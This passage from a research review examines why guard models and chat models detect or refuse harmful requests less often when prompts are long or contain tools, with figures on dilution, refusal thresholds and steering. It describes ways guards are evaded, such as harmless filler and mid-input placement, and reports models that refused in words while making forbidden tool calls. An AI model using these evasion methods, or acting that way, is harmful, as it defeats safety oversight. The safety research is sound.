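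Diluted attention also doesn't necessarily change what a layer passes on. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) points out that a layer can discard the contribution of irrelevant tokens if it lies in different dimensions from the contribution of relevant ones. The remaining vector is smaller but points the same way, and the usual rescaling before the next step can restore its size. For the harm signal to survive in this way, filler text would have to add almost nothing to the dimensions that carry it.

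In document search, researchers have looked inside a model and found that irrelevant text weakens the signal from relevant text. Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to name the one document, among hundreds or thousands in its prompt, that answers a query. As the collection grew from 500 documents to 10,000, accuracy fell from 95.8% to 0.2%. At the layer where the model selects its answer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01, while the output as a whole shrank by only 36%, because irrelevant documents had replaced much of the right document's contribution. At 5,000 documents, at least one attention head in that layer still ranked the right document first for a third of the queries, but the heads combined did so for only 6%. A version trained with attention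 scores that increase with the number of documents performed much better as the collection grew, which supports dilution as the cause. However, the irrelevant documents in this test were often deliberately similar to the right one, so they competed with it more than an encyclopedia article would with a phishing request.

### Guard models on long inputs

In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) ran the most thorough test of dilution for harmful content. They inserted short, labeled texts from 17 safety benchmarks into Wikipedia passages, making inputs of 256 to 32,768 words. To keep the filler harmless, they dropped any passage that any of several guard models had flagged. They tested 13 guard models, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting, for 15 configurations in all.

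Unsafe recall, the share of harmful texts that a guard flags, fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs, while recall of safe texts fell by about one point. So on longer inputs the guards mostly shifted towards labelling texts "safe", rather than making more errors in both directions.

The average hides large differences between guards, as these five show.

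| Guard | Unsafe recall at 256 words | At about 4,000 words | At about 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 84% | 81% | 69% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 92% | 87% | 50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 26% | 15% |
| Nemotron Guard V2 8B | 64% | 17% | 25% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86% | 14% | 0.1% |

Nemotron Guard V2 was one of three configurations that recovered slightly at the longest inputs, which dilution alone doesn't predict. Dilution also doesn't fully explain WildGuard's collapse. At 32,000 words, about 40% of its outputs were not in a readable format, and the researchers counted these as wrong answers. Three other guards had the same problem less often.

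Length alone might lower a guard's recall, so Chen and colleagues also tested inputs that repeated the harmful text until they reached the target length. Recall on these inputs fell by 18 points, from 85% to 68%. With harmless filler, it fell by 51 points, from 76% to 25%. Length alone seems to account for perhaps a third of the total loss, and the rest depends on the content of the added text.

Repeating the text is a good control because it keeps the harmful share constant, but it also gives the guard hundreds of copies to detect, so a guard that misses most of them can still answer correctly. The 33-point difference therefore combines the benefit of avoiding dilution with the benefit of repetition.

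Filler other than Wikipedia text also lowers recall. With six of the guards and a smaller set of harmful texts, recall fell by 41 points when the filler was chat conversations, 35 when it was computer code and 33 when it was Chinese text. Filler on the same topic as the harmful text reduced recall by about 2 to 4 points less than random filler did. If filler lowered recall only by competing for attention, related text should have lowered it more. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the guard primed for risky subjects.

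Position affected recall far more than topic did. Guards caught harmful prompts more often at the start or end of an input than in the middle, and the difference grew from about 7 points at 256 words to 31 at 16,000. At a given length, the harmful text makes up the same share of the input in every position, so share alone can't determine recall. A version of the dilution view could still explain the result if attention heads give higher scores to tokens near the edges, because harmful text in the middle would then have a smaller scoring advantage over the harmless text.

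### From attention to the verdict

Chen and colleagues also measured attention in six of the guards. For each guard, they summed the attention to the harmful text from the token that produces the verdict, then averaged it over all heads and layers. This average fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, depending on the guard, as the input grew from 256 to 32,768 words.

The toy head's attention to the harmful text fell 27-fold over almost the same increase in length. To match the smaller measured fall, each harmful token would need roughly 150 to 310 times the weight of a harmless one, instead of 20 times. The measured average probably combines heads that keep attending to the harmful text with heads whose attention to it falls quickly. The guard's own instructions and template markers also take part of the attention at every length, which reduces the effect of adding filler. Dilution therefore does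 occur in these models, but it is much weaker than one would expect from token counts alone.

The verdicts still changed a lot as filler accumulated. In all six guards, the average margin between the model's raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe" shrank, and in several the typical harmful text ended up with a higher score for "safe". When the researchers repeated the harmful text instead of adding filler, attention on it rose and the margins did not generally shrink.

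To check whether length alone explained why these changes go together, Chen and colleagues compared the 48 combinations of six guards and eight lengths, controlling for length. Attention on the harmful text correlated with the margin at 0.65 and with recall at 0.56, and the margin correlated with recall at 0.83. The correlation between margin and recall is weak evidence, because a guard's verdict is more or less the sign of its margin. The correlation between attention and margin is more informative, but it pools all six guards, which differ in many ways besides attention. Chen and colleagues call the pattern consistent with a causal chain but do not claim that it proves one.

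A small set of heads accounted for a disproportionate share of the attention on harmful text. The researchers ranked heads by how much more attention they gave to each harmful token than to each filler token, and by how consistently they did so across lengths. Most of the top 5% were in layers between 40% and 70% of the way through the model. Most of these heads were already selective in the general-purpose models that developers had built the guards from. Guard training made them more selective and did not shift this function to different heads.

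Two interventions tested whether any of this affects the verdict. Both used inputs of 8,000 words or more.

In the first experiment, the team hid all the filler from the guards, leaving only the harmful text and the template visible, and recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead hid the harmful text and left an equal amount of random filler visible, the guards answered "unsafe" 24% of the time. This shows that removing the filler helps because the harmful text remains, not because the input is shorter. But in that second condition the guards had no harmful text to detect, so some of the apparent detections in the full inputs may also have had other causes.

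In the second intervention, they multiplied the attention that the selective heads gave to the harmful text. Doubling it raised recall by 1.5 points, and multiplying it by eight raised recall by 6.4 points. The same change in randomly chosen heads didn't help. This is the best evidence that attention in the selective heads contributes to the verdict, but the effect is modest. An eightfold boost more than reverses the three- to fivefold fall in attention, yet it recovered less than a third of the recall that hiding the filler did. The intervention changed only a few heads, and only at the last token. Filler may also interfere at earlier positions, where the guard first gathers information about the harmful text, or by some route other than attention.

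Chen and colleagues used these findings to design remedies, including splitting long inputs into chunks, which restored much of the lost recall.

### Finding harmful sentences in a list

Chat models show a similar weakness when asked directly to find harmful content. Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025), in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, gave three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters a numbered list of sentences and asked which ones were toxic, offensive or hateful. This setup crowds the prompt in two ways at once, with longer text and with more items to judge.

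As harmless sentences were added to a fixed number of harmful ones, up to 200 sentences in total, the models found fewer of the harmful ones. Precision, the share of flagged sentences that were harmful, also fell. Some fall in precision is unavoidable because a longer list offers more harmless sentences to flag by mistake, but that does not explain why the models missed more of the harmful ones.

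In a separate experiment, Ghorbanpour and Fraser fixed the prompt length, at between 600 and 6,000 tokens, and raised the harmful share from 5% to 50%. Both precision and recall for harmful sentences improved as the share rose. A combined score that also counts accuracy on harmless sentences levelled off or declined above 25%, because the models began to flag too many harmless sentences. The 25% optimum therefore balances missed harmful sentences against false alarms, and harm doesn't become harder to detect above it.

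The models were better at estimating how much harm a list contained than at identifying the harmful sentences. The proportion of sentences they flagged stayed close to the true proportion even when many of the individual choices were wrong. An averaged signal would produce this pattern, because an average over a list can reflect the overall level of harm quite accurately without preserving which sentences it came from.

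Some of the recall lost in lists may instead come from a stricter standard for calling text harmful, with the underlying signal unchanged. Given one sentence at a time, Llama 3 labelled 71% of a hate-speech dataset as hateful, when the true figure was 38%. It caught 89% of the hateful sentences partly because it flagged so many. When the sentences came in a list, it flagged far fewer. The experiment recorded only the models' answers, so it can't distinguish a stricter standard from a weaker signal.

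The position of the harmful sentences also mattered. In lists of 1,500 tokens, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 found them most reliably in the first third and least reliably in the last. Mistral did slightly better in the middle on two of the three datasets, which Ghorbanpour and Fraser attribute to its sliding attention window. The guards in the LongGuard experiments were weak in the middle, so no one position can be assumed to be safe in general. The chat models also recognised explicit abuse more reliably than implied abuse, whether they saw the sentences in lists or one at a time.

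### Dilution or a shifted signal

The harm signal in a long prompt may have weakened or moved, like the invented activations that shrank or turned. Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, found that much apparent dilution can be the signal moving.

The detector in that study, kNNGuard, reads an ordinary chat model's activations at the last token of a prompt and scores the prompt by the closest matches among stored activations from 50 harmful and 50 permitted examples. When the stored examples were short, its AUROC averaged 0.742 on short prompts and 0.554, close to guessing, on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens. When Ronchetti replaced them with long examples, AUROC on the long prompts rose to 0.722. The last token of a long prompt therefore carried nearly as much usable information about harm as that of a short one, but in a region of activation space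 where comparison with short examples worked poorly.

Reading the activations at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised AUROC further, to 0.828. Ronchetti attributes this gain to avoiding dilution at the last token. That explanation is plausible in general, but the long harmful prompts in this dataset were harmful nearly throughout. A separate text classifier could recognise them about equally well from the beginning, middle or end. With so little harmless text to dilute the signal, the gain may simply come from taking several readings.

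A clearer case for dilution comes from probes that Google DeepMind built to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained several probe designs on activations from short prompts and tested them on attack requests placed before, after or within large amounts of code. Every design scored each token, but they combined the scores differently.

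| Way of combining token scores | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 14% | 99% | 0.5% |
| Average weighted by softmax | 10% | 88% | 0.0% |
| Highest score in each of several heads | 15% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Softmax average, trained on long prompts too | 9% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

The first two designs missed almost all of the attacks. The third found nearly all of them in the same kind of activations, so the tokens of the request must still have carried a readable harm signal that averaging had hidden. The third design also raised more false alarms, because a prompt with hundreds of thousands of tokens is more likely to contain one that scores highly by chance.

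The last row complicates the dilution view. Attention heads also compute softmax averages, and here a softmax average worked well once Kramár and colleagues had trained it on long prompts. At least at these lengths, dilution resulted from training on short examples, and a model that learns large enough score gaps can largely avoid it. Developers mostly train guard models on short texts, but a chat model given safety training on long documents might dilute the harm signal much less.

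### What carries over to refusal

A guard model must classify its input as harmful or harmless, but a chat model can start replying without first determining whether anything in the prompt is harmful. Evidence from guard models can therefore show that harmless text weakens harm detection, but not how much a chat model's refusals depend on the same process.

*Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025) gives some evidence that the signal weakens in models that refuse. It reports that activations project less strongly onto the refusal direction as more harmless reasoning precedes the answer. The effect on behaviour is less consistent: when *When Refusals Fail* (2025) padded the prompts of several AI agents with up to 200,000 tokens of other material, some agents refused harmful tasks less often and others refused more often. Dilution alone should have reduced refusals in every agent. An agent might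 refuse more because long inputs shift its activations in the way Ronchetti observed, or because it gives up on difficult prompts of any kind. Counting refusals would not distinguish these explanations.

Dilution is least convincing as an explanation when the list of tasks is short. If the phishing request has 50 tokens, and the sum and the menu have 100 between them, the toy head still gives the request 91% of its attention. Even a head that spread its attention evenly across the tokens would give the request a third. The model is therefore unlikely to miss the harmful words. In the batches that Kim and colleagues studied, models also attended more to the harmful question when they answered it than when they refused.

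## The view that harm is still recognised but refused less often

A model that attends to the phishing request while writing the email has probably not overlooked the harmful words. It may recognise the harm but still not refuse. This is possible because harm and refusal have separate directions in the model's internal representations, as Zhao and colleagues found with single requests. On this view, adding other tasks leaves the harm signal readable but makes it less likely to lead to refusal, so a model could refuse one prompt and comply with another that has the same harm score.

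The best evidence comes from tests in which the model receives a single request along with a set of tool schemas, which give it a new way to act.

### Refusals with and without tools

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) gave six leading models of the time harmful requests along with tools that could carry them out. All six sometimes refused in words while calling the forbidden function. One model said it had to follow data protection rules but queried and exported restricted clinical data in the same exchange. When the system prompt told the models to check whether each action was authorised, there were still 219 cases in which a model refused in words but made the call.

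Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues looked for the cause inside eight open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They took harmful requests from AgentHarm, a benchmark that pairs each request with the functions needed to carry it out, and presented every request under five conditions:

- **Conversation:** the prompt asks for an answer in prose and contains no tools.
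- **Agent role:** the system prompt describes an autonomous assistant that acts through tools, but the prompt still contains none.
- **Tools visible:** the prompt adds schemas for seven general tools and for the harmful functions, but still asks for prose. The system prompt does not urge the model to use tools.
- **Tools visible and urged:** the same, except that the system prompt does urge the model to act through tools.
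- **Tool instruction:** the prompt tells the model to carry out the request with the tools.

The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | Conversation | Agent role | Tools visible | Tools visible and urged | Tool instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 97% | 99% | 79% | 74% | 54% |
| Qwen3 32B | 97% | 97% | 81% | 73% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% | 96% | 55% | 40% | 10% |
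| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% | 97% | 72% | 64% | 61% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 73% | 81% | 64% | 54% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 94% | 94% | 87% | 85% | 78% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95% | 92% | 86% | 79% | 67% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 100% | 98% | 89% | 83% | 79% |

Refusal rates fell by between 15.5 percentage points (Gemma 4 12B) and 84.4 points (Llama 3.1 8B) from conversation to tool instruction. The agent role alone had little effect, and it raised refusal more often than it lowered it. Visible tools lowered refusal in every model, even though the prompt asked for prose. They accounted for 35 to 88% of the total fall when the system prompt urged tool use, and for 23 to 62% when it did not.

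In one case, a user asked Qwen3 32B to book a hotel and tell clients where to meet for a drug handoff. In conversation, the model declined to help with anything illegal, but when it had tools, it searched for a hotel, looked up the clients' addresses and emailed each of them about the meeting.

The pattern also appeared in a smaller test with 250 requests to send someone's private information to an unauthorised person. Llama 3.1 8B refused 99.6% of these in conversation and 0.4% when told to use a tool. The refusal rate of gpt-oss fell by only 4.4 percentage points, which could be noise.

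### Harm scores with and without tools

Rodríguez and colleagues tested whether the models still represented harm by computing one harm direction from conversations and another from prompts with a tool instruction. They used activations from a late layer at the last token before the reply. The conversational direction separated harmful from harmless tool prompts with an AUROC of 0.758 to 0.913 across models, compared with 0.811 to 0.947 on conversations. The AUROC fell most in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.947 to 0.809. Refusals also fell furthest in that model, but the direction still mostly ranked harmful tool prompts above harmless ones.

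This direction probably doesn't measure only a coming refusal, although the harm and refusal directions were closely aligned at the last token in these models, with cosines of 0.76 to 0.97 of the highest value that measurement noise allowed. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 90% of the harmful tool requests, but the direction computed from its tool prompts still separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.892. A score that tracked only refusal could hardly do so well when the model refused so few of either.

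The harm signal does change form when tools are present. The conversational and tool harm directions had cosine similarities of 0.22 to 0.71, whereas two directions computed from separate halves of the same kind of prompt had similarities of 0.94 to 0.99. In most models, the conversational and tool directions were further apart in deeper layers. They evidently overlap enough that each can rank the other kind of prompt by harmfulness, but a probe trained on conversations detects only part of the harm signal in a tool prompt.

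The neurons that contribute to the signal also differ between conversations and tool prompts. For each neuron in four late MLP layers, the team measured how much more it added to the harm score on harmful requests than on harmless ones. In the seven dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, these contributions were nearly the same across separate halves of the requests (correlations of 0.96 to 0.98). Between conversations and tool prompts, the correlations were only 0.11 to 0.45 across all eight models.

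The team then tested whether these differences mattered by holding selected neurons at their average values for harmless requests. In all seven dense models, disabling the neurons most specific to conversation lowered the conversational harm score more than disabling the tool neurons did. For tool prompts, disabling the tool neurons lowered the score more. If tools only weakened one shared pathway, the same neurons should have had the largest effect on both kinds of prompt. The same experiment with attention heads showed no consistent separation, so the separation seems to be in the MLPs.

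### One harm score and two refusal thresholds

AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so these figures do not show whether the models refused less often because the harm scores fell or because the refusal threshold rose.

In the invented example, the phishing request has a harm score of 5.2, whether or not the model has an email tool. Suppose the model refuses requests above 2.9 in conversation but only those above 6.0 when it has the tool. It would refuse to write the phishing email in conversation but send it when it has the tool. It would refuse a more blatant request, with a score of 7, in both settings. A separate alarm set at 2.9 would catch the phishing request in both settings, but not if dilution had lowered its score to 2.6.

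Rodríguez and colleagues distinguished the explanations by comparing conversations and tool prompts with the same harm score. Models refused less often with tools. Among the third of requests with the lowest harm scores, refusal rates were 43 to 98 percentage points lower with tools. In most models, the gap was smaller among the requests with the highest scores.

The refusal threshold is the harm score at which a model refuses half the time. It was higher with tools than in conversation in all eight models. With tools, the threshold fell within the range of the harmful requests' scores in every model. In conversation, it fell below that range in five models, because they refused most of even the mildest harmful requests. For those five, the size of the difference therefore depends on extrapolating beyond the data.

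In the dense models, however, 81 to 100% of requests had a lower harm score in the tool version, by an average of 0.69 to 1.25 standard deviations. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) likewise reports that schema formatting moves harmful requests away from the refusal direction. Rodríguez's team compared the shift in harm scores with shifts along 400 random directions and found it unexceptional, between the 26th and 60th percentiles. They conclude that tools do not specifically reduce the model's perception of harm.

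The lower scores may still matter even if that conclusion is right. If later layers respond to the harm score, a drop in it weakens refusal whether or not other directions moved as much. The comparison at equal scores is better evidence because it shows a gap that lower scores can't explain. Both changes probably contribute, but the study does not estimate how much of the lost refusal comes from each.

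### The same distinction in behaviour

Researchers can look for a moved threshold without reading activations if they also count refusals of harmless requests. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, uses the share of harmful requests that a model refuses, H, and the share of harmless ones that it refuses, F:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, measures how well the refusals separate harmful from harmless requests. The threshold, c, rises when the model refuses fewer requests of both kinds.

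Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) give a clear example in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*. They attached an empty white image to requests that never mentioned one. Without the image, a version of LLaVA 1.5, an open model that accepts images, refused 61.8% of harmful requests and 20.9% of harmless ones. With the image, it refused 29.3% and 4.8%. The model refused less often, but its refusals still separated harmful from harmless requests about as well as before. Sensitivity, which measures that separation, stayed at about 1.1, while the threshold for refusing rose from 0.25 to 1.10.

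The image can move the threshold without changing how the model processes the text of the request. In 19 of the 22 configurations tested, the image came after the text, so the activations on the request's words were identical with and without it. The threshold still moved clearly in 14 of those 19. In Qwen3-VL 8B, the researchers added the image's average effect on the last input token's activations to prompts without an image. Refusals of 100 harmless requests rose from 44 to 65, compared with 81 when the image was present. Adding a random change of the same size had no clear effect.

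Across all 22 configurations, the image made ten stricter and seven looser, so extra material can move the threshold either way. Explaining lost refusals by a higher threshold therefore also requires explaining why tools or tasks raise it. Sensitivity also changed in some configurations, clearly falling in eight and clearly rising in three. Zhang and colleagues make no claim about whether the image changes the model's judgement of harm, which can't be determined from their refusal counts alone.

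Text instructions can have a similar effect. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested eight kinds of system prompt on 13 models and found that the prompt changed the refusal threshold much more than the sensitivity. The average threshold was 0.30 when the prompt stressed refusing and 0.55 when it stressed answering. Sensitivity ranged only from 2.25 to 2.46.

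### Suppressing refusal after the signal has formed

If a model can recognise harm without refusing, something must be able to interrupt the process between recognition and refusal. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, interrupted it with a "compliant persona" direction. They found this direction by comparing activations under instructions to answer every question fully with those under instructions to be evasive.

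They added this direction at layer 20 of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers and gave the model 313 harmful requests. They then tried to restore refusal by adding the refusal direction at different layers or by removing the persona.

| Intervention in Llama 3.1 8B | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| None | 97.4% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% |
| Persona, with refusal direction added at layer 14 | 2.6% |
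| Persona, with refusal direction added at layer 22 | 42.8% |
| Persona, with refusal direction added at layers 22 and 24 | 65.5% |
| Persona, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% |
| Persona, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% |
| Persona, with a random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% |

Adding refusal early had almost no effect, while adding it after the persona restored much of the lost refusal. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona stops the model from expressing a refusal it has already computed. The persona had a weaker effect in Qwen2.5 7B, where it lowered refusal from 69.0% to 31.9%, and adding refusal also worked only in the late layers.

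The experiment's design partly determines this result. A vector added at layer 20 cannot affect earlier layers, so the suppression had to appear late. Removing the persona at layer 20 only undoes the intervention. Removing it at layer 22 is more informative, because two layers had already processed it and refusal still recovered to 85.9%. The experiment therefore shows that a normal refusal signal in the first 19 layers does not guarantee a refusal, but not whether anything in an ordinary prompt suppresses refusal at the same stage.

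The persona vector may also partly cancel the refusal signal directly. Zhong and Li consider its cosine with the refusal direction, −0.18 in Llama, too small for that explanation, but they added the vector at three times a reference length, so its component against refusal was about 0.54 of that length (3 × 0.18). The lost refusals did not all become useful help for the user. In Llama, their judges classed 42% of the replies as harmful and 56% as neither refusals nor harmful, which usually meant incoherent or off-topic text.

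Experiments that skip layers to save computation also show that a model can recognise harm without refusing. Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, studied a version of Llama 3 8B that could skip layers in its second half. It gave harmful answers to 42% of a set of jailbreaks, compared with 8% for the original. Harmful intent was detectable in earlier layers, yet running or skipping a single later layer could determine whether the reply was safe. Restoring some of the skipped layers made replies less safe, which is evidence against the idea that safety checks merely need more processing.

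A more direct test for tool prompts is to restore the weakened signal and see whether refusal returns. Gupta and colleagues reset the refusal projection of each tool prompt to its value for the matching request without tools. This stopped 90% of the unsafe tool calls in Gemma 3 27B, but only 13 to 34% in Llama 3.1 70B, Mistral 7B, Qwen3-14B and Command R 7B. When the reset stopped an unsafe call, the model usually made no tool call instead of a safe one.

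If a weaker projection were the whole cause, the reset should have stopped most unsafe calls in every model. The result in four models therefore favours a change in how the model uses the signal. But the reset would also fail if the direction it used were a poor measure of refusal, as may be true for most of these models. Command R provides the strongest evidence because its direction had passed the stricter check, and it still made about two-thirds of its unsafe calls after the reset. That figure comes from only 12% of its prompts, because the model rarely made unsafe calls even without the reset.

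### Doubts about the tool comparison

Rodríguez and colleagues measured refusal differently across conditions. In conversation, a guard model judged whether the reply was a refusal. When tools were present, a program checked whether the tested model had called a harmful function. A second judge rechecked 40 conversational replies per model and agreed with the guard model on 68 to 95% of them, with the lowest agreement on Ministral. In the visible-tool conditions, the program could miss a model that followed the request for prose and wrote harmful advice, so the true loss of refusal there could be larger than the table shows.

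The loss could also be smaller than it looks, because some conversational refusals may be due to missing tools instead of harm. The team excluded replies that gave only this reason, but many refusals gave no reason. For Llama 3.1 8B, 65% of conversational replies to harmful requests were unexplained refusals, and only 29% mentioned harm. This model had the largest fall, but its original refusals are among the hardest to interpret. Qwen3 8B's refusals are easier to interpret, because about 96% of its conversational replies cited harm.

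The benign requests raise the same concern. By the same count, the eight models refused 23 to 61% of them in plain conversation. The threshold for refusing in conversation may be very low, as the team's account implies. Or some refusals may have had little to do with harm, which would make the threshold look lower than it is.

The team switched off extended reasoning wherever it could. Reasoning first might reveal that a planned tool call conflicts with the model's judgement of the request, or it might produce a rationale for making the call. The neuron results did not carry over to gpt-oss, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through only some of its parameters. Its refusals fell too, so the behaviour appears to be more general than the mechanism found in the dense models.

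Nobody has established where in training the difference arises. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, gives one reason to suspect the later stages. In OLMo 3, an open model with published training checkpoints, the directions that represent moral content formed during pretraining on general text. The final refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with its closest precursor from that stage, so later training must have produced most of it.

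If developers teach refusal mainly through conversations, a model might recognise harm in any format but refuse reliably only in conversations. That would fit the tool results, but Reblitz-Richardson did not test tools, and moral content is broader than the harm of a request.

Dilution remains a competing explanation when tools return a lot of material. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) found weaker refusal in models that examine images with tools and attributed it partly to the original request becoming less prominent as tool results accumulate. Repeating the request and image before the final reply partly restored refusal. Rodríguez's main experiments measured the model's first response, before any tool had returned results, so accumulated results cannot explain the fall there.

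### From tools to several tasks

Applying these results to batch prompts is an uncertain inference. Tools give the model a way to carry out the harmful request, but tasks such as a sum or a menu do not, so a list of tasks may not raise the refusal threshold as tools do. In Rodríguez's experiments, the agent role alone barely changed refusal, which suggests that a general expectation of helpfulness is not enough to reduce it. The blank images moved thresholds in both directions, so additions to a prompt do not always make models more permissive.

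Combining several tasks could still plausibly raise the threshold for refusal. A model that has just solved a sum and translated a menu may keep helping when it reaches the phishing request. Those answers could act somewhat like Zhong and Li's compliant persona, suppressing a refusal the model would otherwise express. No experiment has checked whether a series of harmless answers moves the activations along that direction.

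If crowding raises the threshold for refusal, the model should refuse the phishing request less often when it is fourth in a list than when it is alone, even if the harm score just before the model starts its answer to that request is the same in both cases. Refusals should also fall most for mildly harmful requests, while the model continues to refuse the most blatant ones.

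## The view that other instructions and formats shift the refusal signal

A user who asks for the phishing email might also ask for British spelling or a reply in JSON. Neither request adds much length to the prompt, is hard to follow, or gives the model a new way to do harm. If the model refuses less often when one is added, then limited capacity, dilution and the usefulness of tools all seem like poor explanations.

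Researchers have proposed two explanations other than a weakened refusal signal. The added text may shift the activations so that harmful and harmless requests no longer differ along the direction found with simple prompts, or it may start a competing process, such as picking an answer letter or filling in a function call, that determines the reply before the model can refuse. In either case, strengthening the original refusal direction may not restore refusal, whereas it should if the extra text had only weakened the signal.

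### Neutral instructions

*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, is the closest test of added instructions. Adding neutral instructions to harmful requests lowered refusal in models of several types and sizes. The researchers then used differences in means to find directions for refusal, harm and instructions in Qwen3 1.7B, a very small open model. The directions partly overlapped but also held separate information about harm and about instructions.

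When a prompt included neutral instructions, steering with a vector computed from prompts without them did not restore refusal. Steering with vectors related to the instructions did, even though those vectors were unrelated to refusal.

A change in the relevant direction would explain why the original vector failed. Suppose that u is the refusal direction in simple prompts and w is the direction that later layers respond to in crowded ones, both of length one. Steering along u with strength α changes the projection onto w by:

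change = α × cos(u, w)

At a strength of 5, the relevant refusal score rises by 4 if the cosine is 0.8, but by only 1 if it is 0.2. At the lower cosine, most of the push changes the activations in ways unrelated to refusal. Increasing the strength would eventually raise the score enough, but it would also damage the reply more.

The success of the instruction-related vectors is harder to interpret. They may have undone the effect of the neutral instructions, or made the model less inclined to follow any instruction, including the harmful one. The abstract does not give refusal rates, steering strengths or the effect on harmless requests, so the steering may have made the model refuse harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

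### What a tool does and how the prompt describes it

*Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* varied what the prompt asked for, while *Tool Specifications Matter* kept the request the same and varied the format of the tool descriptions around it. For the second study, researchers took 400 harmful requests from a dataset of tool-use scenarios, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 make each one harmless with as few changes as possible, and checked every rewrite by hand. Both requests in a pair share a scenario and a set of tools, so a direction that separates them is less likely to reflect topic or formatting.

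Refusal directions were computed from 70% of the pairs and tested on the rest. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal of the harmful requests fell from 58% in a chat prompt to 3% in an agent prompt. The direction computed from chat prompts had an AUROC of 0.927 on chat prompts and 0.740 on agent prompts. A direction computed from agent prompts had an AUROC of 0.834 on agent prompts. This recovered only about half of the drop in AUROC, so the refusal signal had apparently both changed direction and weakened.

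The team then built up the agent prompt one part at a time and scored each version with the chat direction. The first four rows of the table are cumulative, and the last three are controls.

| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| With a description of the agent's role | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| With instructions for using tools | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
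| With tool schemas | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Chat, padded to the length of the full agent prompt | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Full agent prompt, tools described in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Full agent prompt, schemas filled with invented words | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

The schemas caused the largest single drop in the refusal signal in every model. Padding the chat prompt with harmless role descriptions lowered it only slightly in Llama and Mistral, but reproduced about 30% of the total drop in Qwen.

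The plain-text version removed the JSON punctuation, nesting and type labels but kept each tool's name, purpose and arguments. This brought AUROC in Llama back to 0.885, almost exactly its value with no tools described in the prompt. Replacing the meaningful words with pronounceable nonsense while keeping the JSON structure recovered much less of the lost AUROC in Llama and none in Qwen. So most of the harm score's loss in AUROC comes from the format, and very little from the information about what the tools can do.

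This is some evidence against the idea that models refuse less because tools enable them to do harm. A tool with a meaningless name and description doesn't enable harm, yet the harm scores were still poorly separated. But the researchers measured only scores in this test, not refusals, and the model might well have refused more often when the purpose of its tools was unclear.

They suggest that training on tool use repeatedly pairs schemas with action, so a schema becomes a cue to act. That fits a result from *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, where the activations began to shift as soon as the schemas were visible, without any instruction to call a tool. Neither study tested the explanation by changing a model's training.

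### The schema direction

The comparison between schemas and plain text also gives a direction. For each request, the team subtracted the activation with plain-text descriptions from the activation with schemas, both at the last input token, and averaged the results:

schema direction = average(x with schemas − x with plain text)

They computed the shift caused by the schemas separately for harmful and harmless requests in Llama 3.1 8B. For harmful requests, the shift had a negative cosine with the refusal direction at every layer. For harmless requests, the cosine was negative in the early layers and positive in the later ones. In the later layers, the schemas therefore moved harmful requests against the refusal direction and harmless requests along it, which brought the two groups closer together.

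The researchers also compared these cosines with those of random directions, but that is a weak control. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with any given direction, and almost any real change to a prompt could produce a larger one. The harmless requests provide better evidence because they received the same change of format but moved in the opposite direction in the later layers.

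To test whether this shift affects behaviour, the team kept the schemas in the prompts but subtracted the harmful-request schema direction from Llama's activations while it wrote its reply.

| Outcome | Strength 0 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 | Strength 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused | 5.0% | 47.5% | 20.0% | 0.0% |
| Made a harmful tool call | 95.0% | 45.0% | 2.5% | 0.0% |
| Malformed output | 0.0% | 7.5% | 77.5% | 100.0% |

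At a strength of 4, most of the harmful calls that disappeared were replaced by refusals. At 8, harmful calls almost vanished, but mainly because the model could no longer produce a usable reply. A strength of 12 broke the model, though it would look perfectly safe if judged only by the number of harmful calls.

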